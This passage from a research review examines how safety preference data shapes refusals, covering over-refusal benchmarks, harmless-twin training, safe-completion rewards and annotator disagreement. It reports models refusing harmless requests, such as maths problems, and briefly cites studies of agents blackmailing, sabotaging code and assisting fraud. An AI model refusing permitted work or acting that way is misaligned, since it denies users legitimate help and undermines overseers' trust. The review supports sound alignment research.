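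Preference data can cover such tasks too. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains agents on about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments, using a judge model's pairwise preferences instead of labels for each step. Some tasks are harmful, some are harmless, and others can be completed safely or unsafely. Datasets in which the safe answer is always a refusal lack this last kind. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong files while tidying a folder should have tidied it differently rather than refused. How the pairs are constructed still matters, as Lee and colleagues found with household tasks.

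Another approach adds a training stage between pre-training and alignment fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this stage to train models on synthetic documents that discuss the rules and values a developer wants the model to follow. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then develop different values, depending on the documents used. The method also substantially reduced bad behaviour in agentic tests. How widely a safety dataset affects behaviour therefore depends partly on how the model has learned to interpret the examples, as well as on the prompts the dataset contains. Nobody has shown that the same documents would help a model after later fine-tuning has damaged its safety.

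Agentic settings are also too varied to list in advance. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more failures of frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Preference pairs built around the earlier blackmail scenarios would not directly cover either.

A developer who realigns an agent with chat pairs can fairly easily test whether the repair carried over to tool use by following the matched design of Gupta and colleagues. The developer gives the model each held-out harmful request once as chat and once with its real tools, then counts the unsafe calls among the requests it refused in chat. Running this test before and after realignment, separately for each language and type of harm, would show whether the repair changed the model's actions or only its text.

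## Harmless requests and over-refusal

If every prompt in a safety preference dataset is harmful and every chosen response is a refusal, a model that refuses every request fits the data. Training on such data does not penalize over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

### Two rules that fit the same pairs

Suppose the training pairs include a request for a forged doctor's note, and a user later asks what a genuine doctor's note should contain. The model may have learned to refuse forgery, or to refuse anything that mentions a doctor's note. With either rule, the model prefers the refusal on the forgery pair, so both rules can reach the same DPO loss, and nothing in the data favours the narrower one.

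The two rules can be distinguished with a harmless pair, in which the chosen response answers the question about genuine notes and the rejected response refuses. The narrow rule refuses only the forgery request, while the broad rule refuses both. Suppose each rule gives the response it prefers an implicit reward 2 higher than the other response. The narrow rule then has a loss of 0.13 on both pairs. The broad rule has the same loss on the forgery pair but a loss of 2.13 on the harmless pair, so training pushes the model away from the broad rule. A pair about a cake recipe would not distinguish the rules, because neither refuses the recipe.

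Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested over-refusal with harmless counterparts of their harmful training prompts. One harmful prompt asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents, and its counterpart asked how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. They started from a Llama-3 model without working safeguards, which refused 3.6% of the harmless counterparts. After supervised training on harmful prompts and refusals alone, the model refused all of them, as well as 96% of much vaguer versions, such as a request to discuss how to obtain documents safely from an office.

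The labels in such data can all be correct. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain the effect through gradients. For a harmless prompt $x$ that sounds dangerous, let $y_r$ be a refusal and $y_h$ a helpful answer. The model's preference for refusing is

$$k(x)=\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x).$$

One small step of supervised training on harmful prompts changes it by approximately

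$$\Delta k(x)\approx\eta\,\langle g_r-g_h,\;\bar g\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_r$ and $g_h$ are the gradients of the loss for the refusal and the helpful answer, and $\bar g$ is the average gradient from the harmful examples. If $\bar g$ has more in common with $g_r$ than with $g_h$, the model becomes more likely to refuse the harmless prompt. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Refusals are repetitive, so the gradients from harmful examples point in similar directions and add up.

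The generalization that causes over-refusal also makes a model safer on harms that its training data leaves out. Suppressing it entirely would remove that benefit, so developers usually add examples that show the model when not to refuse.

### How studies measure over-refusal

The most widely used test, XSTest, contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, plus unsafe prompts for contrast. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A model that reacts to the word "kill" would treat this question like one about killing a person.

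Newer tests are larger or more varied. OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories that models often reject, including a hard subset of about 1,000. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces XSB, with 340 harmless and 240 unsafe prompts, and a companion test of multi-turn conversations. The paper also counts partial refusals separately from full ones.

Researchers usually detect refusals by searching for stock phrases or by asking another model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a safety classifier is unsuitable for detecting over-refusal, because a refusal of a harmless request is itself safe content. With a suitable judge, over-refusal is easier to measure consistently than harmful compliance. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, two judges' results correlated at 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance in borderline answers.

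A low over-refusal score does not show that a model is safe, since a model that never refuses scores zero. When Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen3 on PiKacHHU with ordinary DPO, the model refused no XSTest prompts but answered more than a third of harmful requests.

A low refusal rate on one set of harmless prompts doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. Chen and colleagues found that the original Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 20% of their XSTest prompts but 74% of those from OR-Bench's hard subset. Refusal rates on ordinary tasks are even less informative. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that led to refusals on fewer than 1% of reasoning, maths and coding tasks but raised refusals on XSTest by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points. An average refusal rate can also hide differences between demographic groups, which can appear after training on HH-RLHF.

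### Adding harmless prompts

An early solution to over-refusal was to mix safety pairs with general helpfulness pairs. *SAFER-INSTRUCT* (Shi, Chen and Zhao, 2023) warned that safety pairs alone would make a model reject too many requests, but gave this as a reason for its design, not as a measured result. An Alpaca model was trained with DPO on 9,000 pairs, half of each kind. In the helpfulness pairs, the chosen response was an ordinary answer from the Alpaca dataset, and the rejected one was a preferred response drawn at random from the safety data, nearly always a refusal.

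The trained model scored 4.78 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a general conversation test, compared with 4.43 for the original. Neither Alpaca nor MT-Bench focuses on requests that sound dangerous, so the result is weak evidence about over-refusal.

#### Generic prompts and close matches

Xue and colleagues later found that generic harmless data can fail badly. Their experiment resembles realignment because they retrained two models whose safeguards other developers had removed. They used supervised training on harmful prompts and refusals, combined with either about 22,000 Alpaca examples or just 248 harmless twins. The table shows the percentage of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that each model answered and the percentages of harmless prompts that it refused.

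| Harmless data | Llama-3: harmful answered | Llama-3: OR-Bench hard refused | Llama-3: maths refused | Qwen2.5: harmful answered | Qwen2.5: OR-Bench hard refused | Qwen2.5: maths refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.71 | 16.83 | 0 | 90.67 | 10.39 | 0 |
| Alpaca | 1.36 | 99.85 | 95.75 | 0.45 | 99.55 | 30.40 |
| Harmless twins | 7.95 | 59.21 | 0.99 | 4.85 | 51.55 | 0 |

When trained with Alpaca data, the Llama model refused nearly every school maths problem. It declined to try them, which differs from the loss of task skill described earlier. This is surprising after so many examples of answered requests, and the weighting of harmful and harmless examples in the loss may have contributed. Using the twins almost eliminated these refusals, but the share of harmful requests answered rose by 6.6 percentage points. Even with the twins, the model refused far more of OR-Bench's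 hard prompts than it had before training.

The benefit depended on how closely the harmless prompts matched the harmful ones. The Llama model refused 21% of everyday chat requests with the original harmless prompts, 55% with rewrites that could each drop one detail, and 60% with looser rewrites. It also answered fewer harmful requests with the two sets of rewrites, 3.5% and 4.2% compared with 8.0% for the originals. The harmful-request figures count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, so some of the difference may come from safe answers worded in other ways.

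#### The same harmful prompts with and without harmless ones

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) isolated the effect of adding harmless prompts more cleanly in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They selected 1,194 jailbreak prompts that the official Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes answered harmfully, and paired each with one of the model's own safe responses for supervised training. A second training set kept these examples in the same order but alternated them one to one with harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, such as role play.

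| Training prompts | Jailbreaks answered harmfully | Harmless jailbreak look-alikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

Training on plain harmless prompts barely changed refusals of other plain prompts, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the refusal rate to jump to 32%. Adding look-alikes roughly halved the needless refusals but raised the rate of harmful answers by three percentage points. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are jailbreaks and 990 are plain harmless prompts. At these rates, the model trained on the mixed data would give 0.3 more harmful answers on average and about 175 fewer needless refusals. That doesn't settle which model is better, because one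 answer that enables a severe harm can outweigh many refusals.

The choice of harmful prompts also affected the balance between harmful answers and over-refusal. The jailbreaks in the table were the hardest half of those available. After mixed training with a random half instead, the model answered 7.9% of jailbreaks harmfully but refused only 30.0% of look-alikes.

Chen and colleagues used a smaller mixture, with 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 borderline ones from over-refusal benchmarks. After supervised training on it, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 34.0% of held-out prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset, down from 73.5%. Its rate of safe responses to one collection of harmful requests fell only from 99.8% to 97.9%. The same recipe lowered Gemma-7B's refusals on XSTest from 30.2% to 19.1% but raised them on the OR-Bench subset from 37.8% to 41.9%. A developer who used only one of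 these tests could therefore misjudge the mixture.

The GOAL method changes how the model learns from borderline examples. It finds the main directions of the gradients from harmful prompts and removes those directions from the gradients from borderline examples. It also trains the model to represent harmful and borderline prompts differently. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GOAL reduced refusals on the hard subset to 23.0%, while 98.6% of responses to harmful requests were still safe.

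*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) found that training a model to answer borderline prompts, which are harmless requests it tends to refuse, can also weaken its refusal of harmful ones.

#### When harmful prompts alone did less damage

Training only on harmful prompts does not always cause severe over-refusal. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained four models with DPO on pairs that included no harmless prompts, and refusals on OR-Bench stayed fairly stable for three of them. The refusal rate of the fourth, Llama-3.1-70B, rose above 20% with close to 4,000 pairs. In a larger experiment, Llama-3.1-8B trained on 50,000 pairs refused up to 35% of the full test and 70% of the hard subset, while Qwen-2.5-72B remained stable even with 100,000 pairs.

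Garcia-Gasulla et al. advise against mixing safe data with unsafe samples, which conflicts with the results of Xue et al. and Gupta et al. One possible reason is that most of the models Garcia-Gasulla et al. studied had little over-refusal to correct. The training methods also differed, as the other two teams mainly used supervised training. A direct comparison could be made by training the same damaged model with DPO on harmful pairs alone and on mixtures with different shares of matched harmless pairs.

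The balance between safety and over-refusal can also improve without harmless prompts in the training data. Kumar and colleagues presented their DPO pairs from easy to hard and updated the reference model between stages. Their Yi-1.5-9B model then gave harmful answers to an average of 2.6% of requests on three benchmarks and refused 1.1% of XSTest prompts. With ordinary DPO on the same pairs, the rates were 10.3% and 1.6%.

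More safety data usually makes a model refuse more often. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety examples during fine-tuning on maths and found that lower attack success generally came with more refusals on XSTest. But with one dataset, a larger share sometimes raised attack success, so extra examples can make a model less helpful without making it safer.

### Partial answers instead of flat refusals

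Some requests are neither clearly harmless nor clearly harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives two wordings of a technical question about igniting a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutral wording and flatly refused the blunter one, although the information requested was the same.

The researchers describe OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, which the company used for GPT-5. It teaches the model to answer harmless requests fully, give only general information when details could be dangerous, and decline with an explanation and safe alternatives when even a partial answer would be unsafe. In the reinforcement learning stage, each response earns the reward

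$$r=h\cdot s,$$

where $s$ is its safety and $h$ its helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes offering a useful alternative when the model cannot do what the user asked. A detailed but clearly dangerous answer with $h=1$ and $s=0$ earns nothing. A flat refusal with $h=0.1$ and $s=1$ earns 0.1, and a safe partial answer with $h=0.6$ and $s=1$ earns 0.6.

OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two models that otherwise had the same training setup. Human reviewers assessed both models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. The share of answers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the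 safe-completion model.

An automatic grader also rated answers to requests with unclear intent as safer, but answers to openly malicious requests for illicit help as slightly less safe. On malicious requests overall, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain follows from how the scale is defined, because a flat refusal gets the lowest score. The human comparison did not use this scale, so it is stronger evidence that people prefer the partial answers.

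#### Turning the idea into preference pairs

The OpenAI experiment used separate scores instead of preference pairs, and it did not repair a damaged model. A preference dataset could still use the same ordering. If a user asks how employers check doctors' notes, annotators could rank a general explanation above a flat refusal, and the refusal above instructions for evading the checks. DPO on the first comparison makes the refusal less likely, so the dataset would also need pairs in which the instructions are the rejected response.

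When no partial answer would be safe, the chosen response could still be a refusal, with an explanation and a constructive alternative, which is the kind of response *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims for.

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 judged 95.0% of the trained model's answers safe when every chosen response to a harmful prompt was the same short apology, but only 85.9% when GPT-4 wrote the chosen responses. The researchers suggest that some of GPT-4's responses contained harmful content, or that safe answers to harmful prompts taught the model that answering was acceptable.

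#### What annotators must judge

A flat refusal is easy to recognise as safe, but to label a partial answer, an annotator must decide whether its details would help someone cause harm. This can require expert knowledge in fields such as biology or computer security. To support this judgement, OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour so that the test is now whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm. The policy therefore permits a broad overview of common car-theft methods but not practical instructions.

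Annotators must also compare the helpfulness of two responses that may both be safe. They are likely to disagree on these comparisons, since BeaverTails annotators agreed much less often about rankings than about whether a single answer was safe. If an annotator overlooks a dangerous detail in a partial answer and prefers that answer, the pair's label is reversed.

Automatic labelling may introduce errors that favour refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared 480 users' judgements of 3,840 responses with the scores of six reward models. Users preferred partial compliance, while the reward models favoured refusals. A developer who used those models to label preference pairs would often mark the flat refusal as the preferred response.

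Tests of the finished model need the same distinctions. A classifier in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) counted responses to unsafe prompts as engagement when they directed the user to support services, even though they gave no harmful help. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level scale that separates a partial refusal with a useful alternative from a flat refusal. Together with a separate check that the content is safe, such a scale would show whether a realigned model had learned to give safe help or had only stopped using refusal phrases.

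## Who judges what is safe

A safety label records someone's judgement under a particular set of instructions. Two careful annotators can disagree about whether a partial answer reveals too much, yet most preference datasets keep only one label per pair. What a realigned model learns to treat as safe therefore depends partly on who wrote the instructions, who did the labelling and how the developers combined the labels.

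### How a split vote becomes one label

Suppose a user asks how employers check doctors' notes. One response explains the checks in general terms, and the other is a refusal. Ten annotators choose which response the model should give, and six pick the refusal. Majority voting adds one pair to the dataset with the refusal as the chosen response, just as it would if all ten had agreed, and DPO then treats that label as certain.

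A soft label keeps the proportions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes one way to make it: count the votes for each side, split any tie equally between them, and use the winning side's share as the label. Here the label is 0.6, and the DPO loss becomes

$$\mathcal L=-0.6\,\log\sigma(m)-0.4\,\log\sigma(-m),$$

where $m$ is the implicit reward of the refusal minus that of the explanation. The loss is lowest at $m=\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$. Training on all ten votes as separate pairs gives the same average loss.

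When four of ten annotators disagree with the majority, the vote count alone can't show whether they made a mistake or held a different view, because randomly flipping 40% of labels could produce the same split. The best way to merge votes depends on which explanation is right. If annotators are independent and each is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. If the split reflects a lasting difference in values, majority voting overrules the same people on every similar question. The outcome in a small panel also depends on which annotators are chosen. Three annotators drawn at random from a population that splits 60/40 would produce the minority's label 35% of the time.

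Asking annotators the same question again can expose careless answers, and rewriting an ambiguous instruction can show whether they had interpreted it differently. If they still disagree after both checks, the disagreement is less likely to be error.

Even with a soft label, the model's behaviour may not reflect the disagreement. If the two responses start out equally likely and $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 0.41 makes the refusal about 58 times as likely as the explanation. The odds would match the vote, at 1.5 to 1, only if $\beta$ were 1.

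### Harmlessness without a definition

For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues deliberately let crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and found that crowdworkers had interpreted harm very differently. Some asked about violent crime, while one asked what the model would write with alphabet soup. The dataset does not record severity, so it gives training no basis for weighting serious cases more heavily.

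The researchers read 400 conversations to draw up categories, then classified about 4,200 responses, a tenth of those that crowdworkers had chosen as more harmless.

| Category | Share | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Produces nonsense, repeats the question or misunderstands it |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answers the harmful request, or expresses harmful opinions about a group |

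A harmful or confused response could correctly be the preferred one if the alternative was worse, so the last row is not an error rate. The shares are also uncertain, because the researchers classified the conversations themselves and only one of them judged each conversation.

Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge a sample of HH-RLHF, and it rated only 6.6% of the chosen responses unsafe. But most of that sample probably came from the helpfulness set. If all the responses rated unsafe came from the estimated 11,000 harmlessness pairs, they would make up about 30% of the chosen responses in those pairs, which is much closer to the audit's figure.

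#### Uneven refusals

To see what models learn from this data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models that had no extensive safety training. Each had one pass of supervised training on the preferred responses and two passes of DPO. One version of each model used only the helpfulness set, one used all of HH-RLHF, and one used HH-RLHF without the prompts that contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The table shows their refusals on XSTest.

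| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
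| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Refusal rates differed widely between groups, which the averages did not show. The researchers took 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination and substituted each identity term in turn. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people. The rates were 30% for "young" and 20% for "older".

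A likely cause is that "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness set, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness set. This can happen even if every label is correct, because a crowdworker who rightly prefers a refusal to a racist answer also adds an example in which a group's name precedes a refusal.

Training on the filtered data reduced refusals of safe prompts for almost every identity term, which supports this explanation. But the models trained on it also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so weaker safety training overall may account for part of the drop. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they also counted apologies for not understanding the question. This inflates the refusal rates but does not easily explain the gap between groups, since the prompts differed only in the identity term.

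### How much raters disagree

Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per conversation, too few to show how a population's opinions divide. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the US rate the same 350 conversations, many of them attempts to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They excluded 19 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

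Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, that rater's rating of the conversation was unsafe. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

Those totals could arise even if all raters agreed on which conversations were unsafe. Trust and safety specialists, who write guidelines for raters, also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% of all conversations, the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse. Preference pairs built on the crowd's majority would therefore train a model to a more permissive standard than the experts' policy.

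The comparison cannot show which side was wrong. The experts know the policy better, and some raters may have missed a harmful detail. But the experts may apply a stricter standard than the public would choose. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

Majority voting can hide the views of particular groups. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compares models fitted to each demographic group's labels with one fitted to the majority vote. Most groups had rules that marked some items unsafe that the majority had labelled safe.

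#### Ratings from different social groups

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The responses came from a model without safety filtering, and about three people rated each one. In 85.3% of cases, the raters of a response did not all choose the same point on the five-point scale. That figure overstates serious disagreement because it counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different answers.

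The table shows the statistically significant differences between groups after adjustment for the other characteristics. An odds ratio above 1 means the first group was more likely to see the quality in a response.

| Groups compared | Quality | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 0.82 |
| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 |
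| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 |
| Black and White participants | Sensitivity | 1.58 |
| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 |
| Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 |

Men had 18% lower odds than women of rating a response as toxic, which the paper describes as men rating responses "18% less toxic". If 30% of women called a response toxic, this odds ratio of 0.82 implies that about 26% of comparable men would. Political orientation and ethnicity made no significant difference to toxicity ratings.

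People within each group also disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity ratings within each of the six groups used for training. A demographically balanced panel would therefore still have many split votes, and no single member's ratings can represent a group.

### What models learn from different raters

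Ali and colleagues then tested whether these differences affect a trained model. They used DPO on seven open "uncensored" models, which have 1 to 14 billion parameters and lack the usual safeguards. For each comparison, they trained one copy of a model on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings for each, and had GPT-4o-mini score the copies' outputs from 0 to 1.

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. These differences were statistically significant but small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. The experiment measured tone more than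 danger, so it does not show whether the choice of raters changes how often a model helps with a crime.

The way the researchers merged the ratings had a larger effect than the choice of group:

| How the ratings were merged | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

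The researchers conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information and that majority voting weakens alignment by suppressing minority views. The amount of data could also explain part of the difference between methods, because keeping every rating gives about three times as many examples as keeping one per response, and requiring unanimity discards most responses. But averaging also gives only one label per response, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating.

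Random tie-breaking may be a simpler explanation for the weak result of majority voting. With about three raters and five possible ratings, ties are common, and the researchers broke them at random. Their majority vote was therefore often close to picking one rater, and the two methods had nearly the same effect. Averaging avoids this problem because it uses all the ratings. The result is good evidence against majority voting on a fine scale with very few raters, but weaker evidence that overruling a minority makes models more toxic.

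The rating scale mattered too. Collapsing the five-point ratings to agree or disagree, and dropping the neutral ones, reduced the improvement in toxicity from 0.242 to 0.198. This simplification discards information about raters' judgments, and a preference pair discards even more.

Research on classifiers has found mixed results for soft labels. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' views on contested comments but made predictions worse on unanimous ones. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that soft labels gave no significant gain over majority labels on disputed hate-speech posts. A model with a separate output for each annotator did worst on those posts. If the same pattern holds for chat models, soft labels could weaken a safety model's preferences in clear cases, where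 firm preferences matter most.

### What clinicians prefer

Having experts judge safety might avoid the problem of untrained crowds. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clinicians' overall preferences agree with their own safety ratings. The clinicians compared pairs of AI answers to medical questions without knowing which models had written them. They also rated each answer from −2 to +2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy.

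For harmlessness, the researchers could compare preferences with ratings in 5,162 cases. The preferred answer was rated no better than the rejected one in 46.0% of these cases, including 4.0% where it was rated worse and about 42% where the two tied.

A tie in safety ratings is much weaker evidence against preference labels than a contradiction. If two answers both give a correct and safe dose and both earn +2, a clinician who picks the clearer one has made no safety mistake. The preference would work as a reversed safety label only in the 4.0% of cases where the preferred answer was rated less safe. When the ratings differed, the preferred answer was rated safer about 93% of the time.

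The true rate of contradictions could be higher, because the same clinician gave both judgements and may have adjusted the ratings to fit the preference. Ties in the ratings also affect training, even when nobody has made a mistake, because DPO then trains the model on whatever else decided the preference.

The rest of the vote appears to have depended mostly on presentation. A statistical model that used only length, clarity and completeness predicted preferences slightly better than one that used only accuracy and harmlessness, with pseudo-$R^2$ values of 0.588 and 0.551. Whether an answer refused or referred the patient onward explained almost nothing. But the first two groups of features overlap heavily, since a model with all the features reached only 0.731. Completeness can also be a safety matter in medicine, for example when an answer leaves out a warning sign.

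The paper's model rankings support its broader claim, that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety, less well than they first seem to. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, had harmlessness failures in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but clinicians did not test every model on the same questions. The within-pair comparison avoids that problem, and it suggests that an expert's overall choice seldom contradicts safety but often gives no information about it. A separate safety rating would identify the pairs where the choice does give information about safety.

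### Models as judges

Developers often use a reward model to choose between responses because it is faster and cheaper than a panel, but different reward models can give very different results. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested five open reward models on harmless fine-tuning data. They first rewrote the answers in three datasets as structured lists, without changing the meaning, and found that chat models usually stayed safer when trained on the rewritten version. For instance, Llama-3 gave unsafe responses to 73.4% of adversarial requests after training on the original answers in a set of Python coding examples, and to 36.7% after training on the rewritten ones.

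The reward models' scores mostly did not predict this benefit. Three models scored the rewritten coding answer lower in 81% to 92% of cases, and a fourth did so in 61%. The fifth, InternLM2, scored it higher in 97% of cases. InternLM2 also had the lowest score of the five on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, so RewardBench scores did not identify the best reward model for this purpose.

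When the researchers split a medical dataset by score, training on the 4,000 highest-scoring examples always left the model safer than training on the 4,000 lowest-scoring ones. But the judge models disagreed about which examples belonged in each set, and how safe the trained model became depended on which judge scored the data.

This is evidence that reward scores poorly predict how training data will affect a model's safety. It does not show that reward models confuse safe answers with unsafe ones, because every answer in the experiment was harmless and a low score for a numbered list of coding steps does not mean the reward model classed it as unsafe. Other studies provide evidence on safety judgements. *Let Them Down Easy!*, for example, reports that reward models favour flat refusals where users prefer partial help.

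A developer can give a model judge a written policy instead of relying on preferences the judge learned from an unknown group of people. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the best-known example, a model compares responses against a list of principles, and its choices replace human harmlessness labels. The policy makes the intended standard visible, but the model still has to interpret it and can misread it systematically.

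### One policy or many judgements

If a written rule wrongly treats every question about doctors' notes as attempted forgery, a consistent judge will mislabel the whole topic. Crowd annotators who reach their own conclusions are less likely to all make the same mistake. But anyone can find the faulty rule by reading it, change it and relabel the data, whereas the reasons behind thousands of votes usually go unrecorded.

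One argument for a single published policy is accountability. Users and critics can see what the developer intended, and auditors can check labels against the policy. A policy can also draw on expertise that most annotators lack, which matters for dangerous chemistry or computer security. Few people would want a model to become more willing to help with severely harmful requests because a minority of annotators saw no problem with them.

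Realignment tries to restore behaviour that followed a particular developer's policy. Preference pairs labelled under a different standard may make the model safe by that standard without restoring the original behaviour. The difference would be greatest on borderline requests, where annotators disagree most.

Ali and colleagues object that principles fixed in advance can impose a narrow set of values and leave out other perspectives. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) uses voting theory to explain the underlying choice. Some voting rules assume a true answer exists and try to recover it from imperfect judgements, while a soft label can preserve valid disagreement. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) goes further, arguing that when the uncertainty is genuine, the spread of votes is the correct training target.

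Developers who preserve disagreement still have power over the result, because they decide who votes, how much each vote counts and which disagreements are valid. A model must also respond to borderline requests, and an even mixture of refusals and answers might satisfy neither side. A policy does not end disagreement either, since the DICES raters all answered the same detailed questions and still often differed from the experts.

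The evidence for keeping individual votes is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of training on them. A developer can apply a single policy and still use the votes to find unclear rules, or groups whose objections the policy doesn't address. Neither is possible if the dataset contains only the majority label.

### Safety norms that differing users share

People who want different things from a system may still agree about what it must never do. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to learn such shared limits from comparisons made by users with different goals. They write the reward of a user of type $z$, for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, as

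$$r(s,a,z)=r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z)+r_{\text{share}}(s,a).$$

The first part of the reward reflects the user's own goal. The second is the same for everyone and equals $-K$ for an unsafe action and zero otherwise. Over $L$ steps, the personal part can differ between two sequences by at most $2L\max|r_{\text{user}}|$. When $K$ exceeds that amount, every user prefers any safe sequence to any unsafe one. For example, with ten steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1, a penalty above 20 is enough. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons would then rank every safe sequence above every unsafe one.

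Such a model still learns the users' personal goals along with the shared limit. If one type of user supplies enough of the data, the model learns that type's entire ranking, including preferences unrelated to safety. Lin and Brown's alternative infers different types of user from the comparisons and learns a set of behaviours that suit each type. For a new task, it combines these behaviours instead of adding the learned reward to the task's own reward.

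They tested this mainly on simulated control tasks, such as moving at a set speed while avoiding forbidden areas. When one type of user supplied ten times as much data as the others, the new method's average performance changed by less than 0.02, on a scale where a method that knows the true safety rule scores 1. The method that adds the rewards together lost at least 0.1. Randomly flipped labels made the new method less safe but hardly affected its task performance.

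The language test was much simpler, with one question, three categories of response and two simulated users. The method produced no harmful responses, but its task score was 0.75, compared with 0.95 for training on the task alone.

All of these experiments assume that users agree about safety. That may be reasonable for severe harms, but it does not fit the conversations in DICES, where the crowd's majority and the experts often disagreed about what was unsafe. If a group does not share the assumed norm, the theorem no longer guarantees that the learned reward will rank safe behaviour first. A group that supplies most of the comparisons could then set the safety standard as well as the goal.

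## How much data realignment needs and how long it lasts

Errors and gaps in large preference datasets matter much less if one well-chosen example can restore refusals. The evidence that it can is strong for chat models that used to refuse, when they are tested on plain harmful requests. The evidence is weaker that such a small repair holds in other contexts, and the one-example experiments did not test whether it survives further fine-tuning.

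### Repair with one refusal

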